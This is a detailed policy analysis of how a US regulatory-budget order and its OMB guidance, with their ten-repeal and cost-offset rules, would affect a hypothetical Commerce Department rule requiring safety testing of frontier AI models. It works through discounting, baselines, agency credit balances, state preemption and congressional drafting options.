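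The usual end-of-year formula discounts the first $100 million by four years, the second by five, and so on, which gives a total of $1.17 billion, 7 percent more than OIRA's figure. OIRA's figure is lower because, in its footnote, OIRA in effect discounts each year of an ongoing cost by one year more than it would discount a one-time cost in the same year. Clark asks for "end-of-period" discounting, which may be the reason, but neither he nor OIRA explains the mismatch. The mismatch slightly favours an agency that offsets an ongoing cost with one-time savings.

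The presumption that costs never end has a much larger effect. At a 7 percent discount rate, the first ten years account for just under half of the total. An issue of *Week in Regulation*, a newsletter from the think tank American Action Forum, covers the Interior Department's repeal of its definition of "harm" to endangered species. The department expects the repeal to save $521 million a year. Counting ten years of savings gives nearly $3.7 billion. OIRA's method would give about twice as much, before any adjustment for the starting year.

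Estimates of the savings from a single repeal can vary widely with the accounting method. In the largest repeal of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it. EPA claimed total cost reductions of $1.3 trillion, according to the American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026). The savings on vehicle technology alone came to nearly $1.1 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. Under the deregulation order's method, EPA put the savings at $769 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *Endangerment Finding Repeal Officially Lands* (2026). A cost and a saving are therefore comparable only if both are calculated by the same method.

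The assumption of a constant yearly cost is also doubtful for an AI rule. The cost could rise if more companies train models powerful enough to be covered, or fall if software automates much of the testing. The charge would be about $1.91 billion if the yearly cost rose by 3 percent a year after 2028, and about $636 million if it fell by 5 percent a year. Both growth rates are invented. Nobody has a reliable forecast of what testing an AI model will cost in 2040, and the presumption gives such distant years a lot of weight.

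### A rule that expires

Commerce could avoid much of this problem by writing an expiry date into the rule. If the example rule lapsed after five years, developers would pay from 2028 to 2032 and the charge would fall by 71 percent, to about $313 million. (Treating each of the five years as a one-time cost would give $335 million, because of the mismatch in OIRA's footnote.)

OIRA presumes that a rule is permanent, so an agency that wants to use a shorter horizon must offer a "specific and credible reason" for it. An expiry date in the rule's text is specific, but its credibility depends on what OIRA expects to happen when the date arrives. Commerce would have a good case if the statute behind the rule also expired in 2032, but a weaker one if it had already announced plans to renew the rule.

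The guidance helps Commerce somewhat, because in Question 28 Clark tells agencies to count costs over the "full duration of the expected effects" of an action, and a rule that ends in 2032 has few effects afterwards. Commerce could also point to the speed of AI development. A rule that defines the most capable models by the computation used to train them may cover the wrong models within a few years, so a fixed date for reconsidering it makes sense for reasons other than the budget.

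If OIRA charged each five-year renewal in full, the charges would eventually add up to the original $1.09 billion, and Commerce would only have spread them out. But when an agency regularly renews a programme by rulemaking, Clark counts only the changes from the previous version. Commerce could then renew the rule unchanged at no further charge, and so run a permanent rule for a total charge of $313 million. OIRA would surely notice this, and could refuse the five-year horizon at the start or decide that an optional renewal is a new rule. Clark's clearest example of a regular update is a rule that a law or court requires every five years, so Commerce could not rely on the cheaper treatment for a renewal it chose to make.

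### What developers already spend

An agency measures a rule's cost against a baseline, the world as it would be without the rule. Money that developers would spend anyway is not a cost of the rule. If developers already spend $60 million of the $100 million because they have promised to or a state requires it, the example rule adds only $40 million a year, and the charge falls to about $436 million.

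The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord should already be doing some of this spending by 2028 if they keep their promises. But that may not be enough to bring the rule's added cost down to $40 million a year. If the rule covered 15 developers that shared its cost equally, and the six signatories already met every requirement, existing spending would account for $40 million a year, leaving $60 million in added cost. The charge for that $60 million a year would be about $654 million.

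Commerce would also have to show that the spending would last. The accord is voluntary, and a company short of money might cut its safety team. If developers would have kept up the $60 million for three years and then stopped, the rule would be the only reason for that spending from 2031 on, and all of it would count as a cost from then. The charge would be about $970 million, more than twice the $436 million for spending that lasts.

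To lower the charge, Commerce has to argue that companies will keep their promises, but to show that the rule is necessary, it has to argue that some of them won't. It can make both arguments if only a few developers are likely to break their promises. Nine careful companies and six careless ones would produce the $60 million baseline, and the rule's benefits would come from making the six change. If all 15 were equally likely to drop their safety measures, Commerce could hardly claim the low charge.

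State law gives a firmer baseline than a promise because a state can enforce it. If a state already made all 15 developers report serious incidents, a federal requirement to report the same incidents in the same form would add almost no cost, leaving aside any savings from replacing the state law. A different form or deadline would add some. If the federal government blocked the state law before Commerce issued its rule, the developers' spending on state reporting might drop out of the baseline, and the cost counted against the federal rule would rise. A rule that carries out a new act of Congress is an exception, since agencies measure its cost against conditions before that act.

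The baseline also gives an agency a reason to start with voluntary measures. When companies make a pledge, it probably needs no offsets. If they then spend money to meet it for several years and would continue without a rule, a later rule that makes the pledge compulsory has little cost to offset.

### Does a delayed model count as a cost?

The $100 million covers only what developers spend on safety measures. A rule may also delay releases. If Commerce required a 30-day government test before every release, customers would have to use older models for another month, and the developer would lose a month of sales from the new one.

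Clark tells agencies to follow Circular A-4, which uses the concept of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up. A rule's cost can therefore include lost opportunities as well as spending on staff and equipment. The guidance does not mention delayed AI models, but Question 25 covers the opposite case, a rule that lets people make or buy something that was previously forbidden. The saving from such a rule is the consumer surplus plus the producer surplus, minus any fixed costs. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus the additional cost of supplying the product.

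The same logic should apply in reverse. If Commerce repealed a 30-day waiting period, it could claim as a saving the surplus that people gained from getting new models earlier, so imposing the period should cost the same amount. Clark also insists in Question 24 that agencies use the same conventions for costs and savings, so an effect that counts as a saving under a repeal should normally count as a cost under a new rule.

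To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose that developers release one important new model each year, and that each provides $1.2 billion more surplus a year than its predecessor. A 30-day delay would lose 30/365 of that amount, or about $99 million. If this happened every year from 2028, it would add about $1.07 billion to the charge, roughly the cost of all the safety measures together, and bring the total to $2.16 billion.

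The result depends heavily on the assumed surplus, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If each new model added $12 billion a year, the delay alone would cost $10.7 billion, and the $100 million for testing and security would add little to the total. The cost would be much smaller if customers could do the same work a month later with no other loss, because postponing $1.2 billion of surplus by 30 days at a 7 percent discount rate costs less than $7 million. A programmer who waits a month for a better coding model mostly loses a month of better work, but a company that plans a single large project may only have to start it later.

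Commerce could argue for a lower figure. The test might not delay anything if developers could run it while preparing the model for release. Some delay might also belong in the baseline. If developers would hold back a public release for 30 days anyway, to give the government early access under the voluntary framework, a compulsory period of the same length would add little.

The last argument is that a delay is a lost benefit rather than a cost, so it does not belong in the budget. Commerce could cite its 2024 proposal for a reporting rule for AI developers, in which the published burden estimate was in hours of work. But that proposal is a weak precedent because it did not require anyone to postpone a release. Question 25 also strongly suggests that OIRA regards lost surplus as a cost, at least when a rule directly prevents people from buying or selling something.

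The administration's economists would probably want Commerce to count the delay. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, cites work by the economist Casey Mulligan, who argues that agencies often count paperwork hours and overlook wider economic losses. He estimates that four large regulators missed $16 of cost for every dollar they reported, and that the other agencies reported, on average, about 59 percent of the costs he expected. Commerce is not one of the four. If its estimate for the example rule also covered only about 59 percent of the cost, the true cost would be about $170 million a year.

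These figures are Mulligan's own estimates for rules issued under Biden. They are little help in estimating the cost of a particular AI rule, but they show what the White House thinks agencies get wrong. An estimate that included developers' staff time but left out the delay would be an obvious target for criticism during OIRA review.

Commerce could not cancel the cost of a delay by approving the models afterwards. If it banned all releases without a licence and then licensed each model, every approval might look like a rule that allowed new activity and produced a large saving. In Question 25, Clark addresses a similar case, warning that the surplus method may not be appropriate where an existing activity would become illegal unless the agency acted. He leaves such cases to OIRA.

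The table shows how the assumptions combine. The rows with a delay use the invented surplus of $1.2 billion a year.

| What the rule adds | Permanent rule | Five-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year of new spending | $1.09 billion | $313 million |
| $40 million a year of new spending | $436 million | $125 million |
| $100 million a year, plus one 30-day delay a year | $2.16 billion | $621 million |
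| $40 million a year, plus one 30-day delay a year | $1.51 billion | $434 million |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest. Commerce and OIRA could disagree about the facts behind any of these rows, and OIRA would have the stronger position because it reviews the estimate before Commerce can issue the rule.

### Costs that Commerce cannot put in dollars

Some losses are too uncertain to estimate usefully, partly because nobody can observe the models that companies decide not to build. The rule might discourage a small company from ever training a large model, or lead a developer to release a product abroad first.

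In Question 30, Clark asks agencies to use their best efforts to put a dollar value on these effects, if necessary by paying for a study. An agency that can't do so before it publishes a proposal has to name the missing costs, explain why it has no figure, discuss what it does know, and ask the public for information that would help it produce a figure for the final rule.

If a cost still has no figure at the end, OIRA decides case by case how much weight to give it, based on how significant and how certain it is. Clark gives no formula for converting that weight into dollars. OIRA could accept Commerce's $1.09 billion and treat the unquantified costs as a reason for caution, or it could ask for more savings than the estimate requires. An unquantified benefit, such as a lower chance of a catastrophe, could not reduce the charge, because benefits are not counted.

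The request for public information would give developers a lot of influence over the figure, because Commerce would have to rely on them for much of the data on sales, testing costs and how long a model waits before release. A developer that opposed the rule would have a strong incentive to submit a high estimate of the cost of delay. Commerce could ask for the data behind the estimate, but companies would probably regard much of it as a trade secret.

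## Where would the ten repeals and the savings come from?

To issue the example rule, Commerce would need ten deregulatory actions and, under the default accounting, $1.09 billion in savings. It could probably find the ten actions, but it has almost no savings. In fiscal year 2025 it completed nine deregulatory actions, and OIRA put their combined savings at zero. The Department of Homeland Security ended the same year with enough actions and savings for three such rules, and Commerce could ask OMB for some of those credits. Commerce could also try to offset the rule's cost by having it displace state AI laws, but this would offset the full cost only if the state laws cost developers more than the federal rule would.

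### Two accounts to balance

Each agency in effect keeps a count of actions and a total of money. Clark counts any final action with total costs below zero as deregulatory. Each such action adds one to the count, whatever its size, and its savings go into the money total. Besides repealing rules, an agency can earn credit by withdrawing guidance or shortening a form.

Agencies can therefore build up the count easily. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists the actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, including a Coast Guard decision to shrink the safety zone around a D-Day event at Conneaut, Ohio. That decision counts as much toward the ten repeals as repealing a billion-dollar regulation would.

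Clark has special rules for several other cases:

- If Congress overturns a rule, the agency generally gets credit for the savings.
- If a court strikes down a rule from before Trump's second term, OIRA decides case by case, once all appeals are over, whether the agency gets credit.
- Withdrawing a significant proposal from before that date may add to the count but brings no savings.
- Routine annual limits on hunting and fishing need no offsets and bring no savings.

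Agencies have to meet both the ten-repeal requirement and the cost offset by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Unused credits never expire. In Clark's example, an agency takes ten deregulatory actions that save $200 million and uses them to offset a rule that costs $150 million. It can keep the remaining $50 million for a later rule, but it has used all ten actions, so the later rule would need ten more.

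Under Clark's definition of an offset, the savings must counterbalance a rule's cost "consistent with the agency's total incremental cost allowance". This suggests that a positive allowance reduces the savings an agency needs but leaves the ten repeals in place. If OMB gave Commerce an allowance of $1.09 billion, the department could issue the example rule with ten trivial repeals and no savings.

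OMB could take the rule into account when it sets the allowance. OIRA promised in *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* to release the 2026 allowances later and to base them partly on the plans that agencies submit. No allowance for Commerce appears to be public, so the comparisons below assume an allowance of zero.

An agency that misses the deadline has 30 days to send the OMB director a plan for catching up. The plan must explain the shortfall and when the agency will make it up. OMB may also suggest that the agency ask the public what else it could repeal.

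### What each agency could afford

Five agencies could plausibly issue a frontier AI rule or something close to it. The table uses their fiscal year 2025 balances from OIRA's final accounting, and the last column compares those balances with what the example rule would require.

| Agency | Deregulatory actions | Regulatory actions | Net savings | Example rules it could afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
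| Commerce | 9 | 0 | $0 | None. It is one action and $1.09 billion short. |
| Homeland Security | 32 | 0 | $47.7 billion | Three. The savings alone would cover 43. |
| Energy | 15 | 0 | $2.3 billion | One. The savings alone would cover two. |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 10 | 1 | $418 million | None. It is ten actions and $672 million short. |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 0 | 0 | $0 | None. It is ten actions and $1.09 billion short. |

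OIRA does not appear to have published agency balances for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Its *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) has only a government-wide projection, so these figures may not reflect credits the agencies have since gained or spent.

The number of repeals required limits Homeland Security much more than the savings required. One example rule would use almost a third of the department's actions but only 2.3 percent of its savings. The department is also preparing another costly rule, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) puts the cost of the proposed version at $1.3 billion and notes that the department could claim an exemption for it. If the department had to offset that rule, it would have enough actions left for two example rules instead of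 three.

The department's savings may be overstated. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, questions the savings from two of the 32 actions, which ended a security programme for chemical plants and its online portal. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so companies were probably no longer paying to comply. OIRA publishes no savings for individual actions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $47.7 billion comes from these two. But the example rule needs so little of the total that any overstatement would matter only if OIRA reopened the figures and cut them drastically.

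The Department of Energy has less room to offset the rule. Its 15 actions include changes to efficiency standards for water heaters and commercial refrigerators. If OIRA also counted a 30-day delay to one new model a year as a cost of the example rule, the total would rise to $2.16 billion, and the department would have to use nearly all its savings to offset it.

Homeland Security and Energy would each also need a statute that let them regulate AI developers, just as Commerce would.

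### The trade commission's court losses

The FTC had no offsets in 2025, but one notice in February 2026 may have given it more than enough savings. FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed three of the commission's recent rules, which covered subscriptions that are hard to cancel, sales tactics at car dealers, and clauses that stop workers from joining a competitor. Courts had already struck down all three. American Action Forum's *Brisk, Cross-cutting Set of Rules* (2026) reports the commission's estimate that ending the associated paperwork will save 2.2 million hours, or $104 million, each year.

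Under OIRA's method, a permanent saving of $104 million a year from 2026 has a present value of about $1.3 billion. The FTC could use that to offset the cost of the example rule and have about $200 million left over. The FTC would still need nine more deregulatory actions, because it expects the notice to count as only one even though the notice removes three rules.

The commission might have earned three credits by publishing three notices. Clark's warning against breaking up coherent rules would hardly apply, since subscriptions, car sales and employment contracts are largely unrelated.

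It is less clear that OIRA should accept the $1.3 billion. The courts had already struck down the rules, so companies would have been free of them even if the FTC had done nothing in 2026. The commission called the removal a "ministerial task" when explaining why it had skipped public comment. Against a baseline in which the rules were already void, the notice saved almost nothing. The argument for counting the money is that Clark lets OIRA give credit for older rules that courts have struck down, so he evidently does not require the agency to have caused the saving.

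An FTC rule on AI would face the same procedural requirements as the rules the courts rejected, and very likely a challenge to the commission's authority. One appeals court struck down the subscription rule because the commission had not issued a preliminary analysis of the rule's effects. Another struck down the car rule because the commission had skipped an advance notice. A district court held that the commission had no authority to issue the rule on employment contracts.

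### Commerce's nine actions and what it could repeal next

Commerce issues many rules, but few produce savings that count under the order. Its nine actions in OIRA's list mostly concern the department's own procedures. Four cover environmental review procedures at separate parts of the department, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the other five, Commerce amended another environmental regulation, eliminated a supplementary regulation on grants, removed a form from its purchasing rules, changed a survey of foreign investors, and revised the licence requirements for exporting firearms.

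By Clark's definition, each of these actions must have reduced costs. OIRA reports savings in millions of dollars, so the reported zero means either that the total rounded down to nothing or that Commerce did not estimate it. The second explanation is plausible for at least the firearms change, since easier exports should be worth something to sellers.

The structure of the department explains much of the shortage. According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, three of its 13 main units issue the vast majority of its regulations:

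- The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) manages fisheries. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) attributes its large number of rules to recurring measures such as catch limits for particular species, and routine measures of this kind bring no savings.
- The Patent and Trademark Office's most important planned rule adjusts patent fees. Fee changes normally neither use nor earn credit.
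- BIS can often claim the national security exemption for its export controls, and exempt actions presumably earn no credit.

In July 2026 Commerce had 93 planned actions marked as exempt, more than any other agency, according to the American Action Forum. The group could not see how some of them qualified for any exemption and suspected officials had labeled them by mistake. If some of those actions would loosen controls, Commerce could gain credits by relabeling them. OIRA has already counted one BIS rule, the firearms revision, as deregulatory.

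Commerce should have little trouble finding a tenth action. The same agenda contains 64 entries marked as deregulatory, enough to offset six regulatory actions if Commerce finishes them all. The department also expected NOAA alone to complete about 14 deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2026. It credits NOAA with another five in 2025, but none of them are on OIRA's list. If the five were routine fishery measures, Clark's exclusion might explain the gap.

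A billion dollars in savings is much harder to find. NOAA's January 2026 rule on deep-seabed mining is the clearest recent example of what a Commerce repeal is worth. It lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The rule's total net savings are about $16.5 million, according to American Action Forum's *Short Week Brings Limited Rulemaking* (2026). NOAA estimates in the rule that applicants will save $2.4 million a year because the combined review is 100 days shorter. Treated as permanent under OIRA's method, that saving is worth about $30 million. Commerce would need about 36 repeals of this size to offset the example rule, or about four to offset the cheapest version, at $125 million.

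NOAA valued the 100 days only by the administrative labour that applicants would otherwise pay for while they waited. It did not estimate the profit from mining sooner, and it described its estimate as partial. When OIRA asks what a 30-day wait costs an AI developer, Commerce could cite NOAA's estimate to argue for counting only staff costs. But this method would also reduce the savings Commerce could claim when it shortens a wait.

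Commerce's plans include a few larger prospects, such as repealing the Biden-era Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, records Commerce's May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent OIRA a replacement on 26 February 2026, apparently the draft chip rule that it withdrew in March.

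A formal repeal of the framework could count as one action, but the savings are doubtful because companies had no reason to spend much on complying with a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. The November 2026 removal of the control on model weights probably earned no separate credit, because the same rule mainly tightened restrictions on chips and OIRA normally counts a combined rule by its net cost.

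BIS also plans to ease export controls on drones bound for certain partners and allies. Commerce could claim much larger savings from this change, because it could count the surplus from every additional sale. No estimate appears to be public.

The largest potential savings are in wildlife protection. NOAA and the Interior Department share responsibility for endangered species, and the Department of Commerce lists a joint action to rescind the definition of "harm" that protects their habitats. Interior expects its repeal to save $521 million a year, or about $6.5 billion under OIRA's method if the savings start in 2026. A sixth of that total would offset the cost of the example rule.

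Commerce may not get a sixth, or any credit at all. Clark leaves OIRA to divide credit for joint actions case by case. Interior's estimate may also cover only its own land and freshwater species. NOAA left the repeal off its list of about 14 expected deregulatory actions, but it also left off the seabed rule, which earned credit.

Commerce could not use the AI rule to justify any of these repeals, because Clark forbids agencies to use the need for offsets as a reason, even a partial one, for a deregulatory action. Each repeal needs its own justification, and if it changes a binding regulation, it normally goes through public comment and may end up in court. So Commerce would have to start the larger repeals well before 2028.

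### Borrowing from another department

Clark treats each cabinet department as a single agency, so its bureaus can share credits. For example, a qualifying repeal of a NOAA fishing rule can offset an AI rule from BIS.

Moving credits between departments requires OMB's consent. An agency that can't find enough deregulatory actions may send the OMB director a written request for another agency's credits, but must do so before it submits its rule for review. The supplying agency is consulted. If the director refuses, the requesting agency must find its own offsets or get an exemption.

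Commerce might need only one action from Homeland Security, because it has nine of its own if it has not used them by then. Homeland Security's 32 actions saved an average of $1.49 billion each, so at least one must have saved that much or more. Transferring that action and its savings would give Commerce its tenth repeal and more than the $1.09 billion it needs.

Homeland Security would have little reason to volunteer credits that it could use for its own rules, especially since Clark offers suppliers no compensation. But he mentions only consultation with the supplier, so the director could probably approve a transfer over the department's objections.

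A director who wanted the example rule could also exempt it or set a generous allowance. The advantage of a transfer is political, because the administration could say that even its AI safety rule had met the ten-for-one requirement. The transfer would require no new repeals, since it would use ones that Homeland Security has already completed.

The two departments could also write the rule together. Clark handles joint rules case by case, and OIRA might let Homeland Security's balance cover the whole cost. Alternatively, Commerce could write a technical standard that has no legal force until Homeland Security adopts it. Clark leaves that arrangement to OIRA as well and asks only that the agencies not count any costs or savings twice.

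### Could the rule pay for itself by displacing state laws?

Commerce might not need to find offsets elsewhere if the example rule also saved developers money. Clark lets agencies combine new requirements and relief in one action when the two are logically connected. He gives the case of a rule that exempts some companies from an existing regulation but requires them to file documents proving they qualify. The net cost of the combined action generally determines whether it counts as regulatory or deregulatory.

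State AI laws are the obvious place to look for savings. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A federal rule that preempted (overrode) such laws would end the cost of complying with them. Suppose the example rule costs developers $100 million a year but saves them $130 million (an invented figure) a year in state compliance costs. Its net cost would be minus $30 million a year, so Commerce would need no offsets, and the rule would itself count as a deregulatory action with savings of about $327 million.

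This is an inference from the guidance, since Clark does not discuss new federal rules that preempt state law. The order concerns the cost of federal regulations, so OMB could decide that relief from state law does not count. But the baseline includes what developers would otherwise pay to comply with state laws. Clark also applies the order to the reverse case, in which a federal agency waives preemption so that a state can enforce its own rules. OIRA may treat that waiver as regulatory or deregulatory, depending on the circumstances. Since a waiver that allows state regulation can count as a cost, preempting state regulation should be able to count as a saving.

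The table shows how the outcome changes with the state costs that the rule removes, assuming that they would otherwise continue forever.

| State costs removed each year | Effect on the money account | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.09 billion charge | Ten repeals needed |
| $60 million | $436 million charge | Ten repeals needed |
| $100 million | No charge | No repeals needed |
| $130 million | $327 million saved | Rule counts as one repeal |
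| $130 million, but OIRA separates the parts | $327 million saved on balance | Ten repeals needed, one of which is the preemption |

As the rule removes more state compliance costs, the net cost to be offset falls gradually, but the number of repeals required drops from ten to zero all at once. If the rule removed $99 million a year in state costs, its net cost would be $1 million a year and it would still need ten repeals, unless OIRA waived them because the cost was so small. If it removed $101 million, it would need none. Commerce would have a strong incentive to find that extra $2 million in state savings, and the estimate of state compliance costs would probably become as contentious as the estimate of the rule's own cost.

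Clark also reserves OIRA's right to consider the regulatory and deregulatory parts of the bundle separately. OIRA may withhold credit or count a rule more than once if an agency combines unlike provisions to improve its ratio. Commerce could easily defend preempting state laws on incident reports in a rule on incident reports. If it also preempted state laws on hiring software or children's chatbots to increase the savings, OIRA would have good grounds to object.

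Even with separation, Commerce could offset the $1.09 billion charge and reach exactly ten deregulatory actions. The preemption would save about $1.42 billion and count as one action, and Commerce could add its nine actions from 2025.

The harder problem is legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that a federal agency can't preempt state law unless Congress has given it that power. No existing statute clearly lets Commerce override state safety requirements for AI models. A valid federal rule displaces state laws that directly conflict with it, but a developer can usually comply with both a federal test and a stricter state test. If a court struck down the preemption and left the safety duties in force, Commerce could lose the savings while the costs remained. Clark tells agencies to take such cases to OIRA.

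Trump has already tried to weaken state AI laws by other means. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also asked the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The same accounting could apply to an FCC standard, but the commission would face the same question about its authority over AI developers.

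The lawsuits could work against the budget strategy, because a state law struck down before the federal rule came out would drop out of the baseline. An administration that wanted to offset a safety rule's costs this way would do better to leave the state laws in place until its own rule was ready.

The invented $130 million may also be too high. The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, which should cost less than a federal duty to test models and protect them from theft. Part of the state spending would continue under the federal rule, because developers would still have to report incidents. If $60 million of the work would satisfy both the state laws and the federal rule, the federal rule would add only $40 million in new spending, and preemption would save $70 million instead of $130 million. The net would still be minus $30 million,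 but Commerce must not subtract the shared $60 million from the rule's cost and also count it as savings from preemption.

The net cost would be negative only if developers spent less on compliance after the rule than before it. That could happen without any loss of safety if one federal report replaced several state reports that required the same information in different formats. Savings from ending state requirements for tests or audits would also count in full, because the budget does not deduct anything for lost protection. A federal rule that required more safety work than the states did would usually have a positive net cost and would still need ten repeals.

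## What changes if Congress requires the rule?

An executive order cannot override an act of Congress. If Congress told Commerce to issue the example rule by a certain date, the department would have to do so whether or not it had found ten regulations to repeal. It would still have to find them afterwards, because OMB lets agencies postpone offsets to meet a statutory deadline but doesn't cancel them. To get rid of the offsets, Congress would have to forbid them in the act, or write the safety duties into the act so that they bind developers without any rule. Some of the main AI proposals of 2026 would write the duties into the act, but none appears to forbid offsets.

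### What a deadline changes

Under section 3(c) of the deregulation order, agencies must provide offsets only "to the extent permitted by law". A statute that requires an AI rule does not usually conflict with the offset requirement, because Commerce can issue the rule and repeal ten other regulations if the statutes behind those regulations allow their repeal.

In Question 6 of the OMB guidance, Clark calls a rule "statutorily required" only if Congress has set both an explicit requirement and an explicit timeframe. His example is a law that tells an agency to issue nutrition labelling requirements within ten years, so the deadline can be distant. If a law says Commerce "shall" issue a rule but sets no date, the rule doesn't qualify, even though the duty is legally binding.

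If Congress requires the rule but sets no deadline, a court can set one. Anyone injured by an agency's unreasonable delay can sue to compel the rule, and Clark treats a court-ordered deadline the same as one set by Congress, even if it comes from a settlement. This route is slow because courts tend to be patient with agencies when Congress has set no date. A settlement also needs the administration's agreement.

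If Congress requires the rule, the agency gets more time to find offsets. Under Question 36, the agency may issue a required rule to meet an "imminent" deadline before it has any offsets, but must then provide the offsets "as soon as practicable". If Commerce finished the example rule a year early, the deadline would hardly be imminent, and OMB could hold the rule back until the offsets were ready.

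Clark sets no date for "as soon as practicable", so the only fixed check is the accounting at the end of the fiscal year. Suppose Trump signed an act on 1 March 2027 that gave Commerce 18 months to issue the rule. The rule would be due on 1 September 2028, and Commerce would have until 30 September to find its offsets or would owe OMB a plan for catching up. If he signed on 1 April instead, the rule would be due on 1 October 2028, the first day of fiscal year 2029. The accounting would come in September 2029, and Trump's successor might have revoked the order by then.

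Until then, the missing offsets could hold up Commerce's other rules, including ones Congress had not considered when it required the AI rule. The AI rule would leave the department ten repeals and $1.09 billion short, minus any credits it had saved. A costly new fisheries rule with no deadline of its own would have to wait or compete for the same repeals.

Section 4(d) of the order lets a rule exceed the cost allowance if a law requires the rule, and it does not tell the agency to make up the difference later. An agency could reasonably infer that it does not have to find savings to offset such a rule. That argument is better than Clark acknowledges, but Clark still demands the savings, and outsiders can't ask a court to settle the question.

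### Provisions that Congress did not order

The extra time may not cover what Clark calls "discretionary provisions" attached to a required rule. Suppose Congress ordered Commerce to require testing and security, and the department added incident reporting on its own initiative. If reporting accounted for $15 million of the rule's $100 million annual cost (an invented split), Commerce might need about $163 million in savings, as well as ten repeals, before it could issue the reporting requirement. It could issue that requirement later as a separate rule, but OIRA might object that Commerce was breaking up a coherent regulation.

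It is often hard to tell which parts of a rule Congress required and which the agency chose. If an act requires "adequate" testing for dangerous capabilities, Commerce has to decide which capabilities to test for, how often, and what counts as a pass. OIRA could call the cheapest adequate test mandatory and everything beyond it discretionary. A more detailed act would leave less room for this argument, but detailed requirements for AI testing may soon be out of date.

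Some statutes go further and forbid an agency to consider cost when it sets a standard. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national air quality standards under such a law. If Congress wrote an AI act this way, Commerce could not weaken a safety standard to make it cheaper to offset. According to Question 21, Commerce would generally still owe the offsets, and it would have to get them from repeals under other statutes that allow it to consider cost.

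### Charging the agency for Congress's decision

The usual baseline for a rule includes any act Congress has already passed. If the act itself required developers to do $80 million of safety work a year and Commerce's rule added $20 million, the rule's own cost would be $20 million a year, or a charge of about $218 million.

Clark rejects this calculation for the regulatory budget. Under Question 29, agencies that carry out a new statute are to use a pre-statute baseline, meaning the world before Congress acted. Commerce would then have to offset the full $100 million a year, or $1.09 billion. It could separately estimate the cost of its own choices for the ordinary cost-benefit analysis under Executive Order 12866, but that estimate would not reduce the amount it must offset.

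Under the pre-statute baseline, costs also include any spending that developers begin early in anticipation of the rule, such as testing their models soon after the act passes.

Without this baseline, an agency could attribute nearly all of a rule's costs to Congress, and very expensive rules would appear almost free in the budget. Companies pay the same amount whoever made the decision, so a budget meant to limit their total burden should count these costs. But the charge makes little sense as a way to discipline agencies. Commerce can't reduce a cost that Congress has ordered, so the charge only makes it cut other regulations to offset that cost.

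If Congress required regular renewals, Commerce could be more certain that OIRA would count only the cost of what each renewal changed. But OIRA could respond by treating the first version as permanent, because the act would guarantee that its costs continued.

### Three ways to word the act

The table compares three wordings for the example rule. The last row is partly an inference, because Clark does not discuss this kind of clause.

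| Congress writes that Commerce... | When could Commerce issue the rule? | What offsets would it owe? | What if it added provisions of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may issue" the rule | When OMB accepts its offsets or grants an exemption | Ten repeals and $1.09 billion by the end of the fiscal year | The whole rule is discretionary |
| "shall issue" the rule "within 18 months" | By the deadline, with or without offsets | The same, as soon as practicable afterwards | They may need offsets before Commerce issues them |
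| "shall issue" the rule "within 18 months, notwithstanding any executive order on offsets" | By the deadline | Probably none | OMB could still demand offsets for them |

The first version would give Commerce the clear legal authority it now lacks, but let the White House decide whether the rule goes ahead. Commerce would still need the OMB director's approval to put the rule on the Unified Regulatory Agenda, and nobody could sue if Commerce never issued it.

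Under the second version, Congress would set a deadline that outsiders could enforce in court. If OMB held the rule past the deadline, a court could order Commerce to issue it. Commerce could also put the rule on the regulatory agenda without the OMB director's approval.

OMB could still argue that the offsets apply under the third version. A "notwithstanding" clause determines which instruction officials follow when two conflict, and OMB could say there is no conflict here because Commerce can issue the rule on time and repeal ten regulations the following year. The better reading is that Congress meant to cancel the offsets. The deadline alone would already have let Commerce issue the rule without waiting for them, so on OMB's reading the clause would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make statutory language redundant.

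Congress could avoid the dispute with a plain prohibition, for example: "No officer of the United States may require the repeal of any regulation, or any other offset, on account of this rule." Clark leaves a rule out of the year-end count if "law prohibits compliance" with the order, and this prohibition would be such a law. Congress could also protect Commerce's additions by extending the prohibition to any rule issued under the act.

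Congress also has gentler options. It could repeal ten minor Commerce regulations in the same act, and these could count as the repeals the order requires, because Clark generally credits an agency when Congress overturns one of its rules. Congress could also write a default standard that takes effect if Commerce misses its deadline, as it did for hazardous waste in 1984. Developers who disliked the default would then have a reason to want the rule on time.

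### Duties that need no rule

The order applies to agencies, not to Congress. If a statute itself required developers to test and secure their models and report incidents, and set fines for violations, those duties would take effect without an agency rule. Developers would still spend $100 million a year, but Commerce would not have to repeal existing rules or find savings to offset that cost.

Requiring the rule by statute is the most reliable way to avoid the order's cost budget, but it makes the requirements harder to update. An agency can revise a technical threshold in a year or two, while Congress may take much longer or never revisit it.

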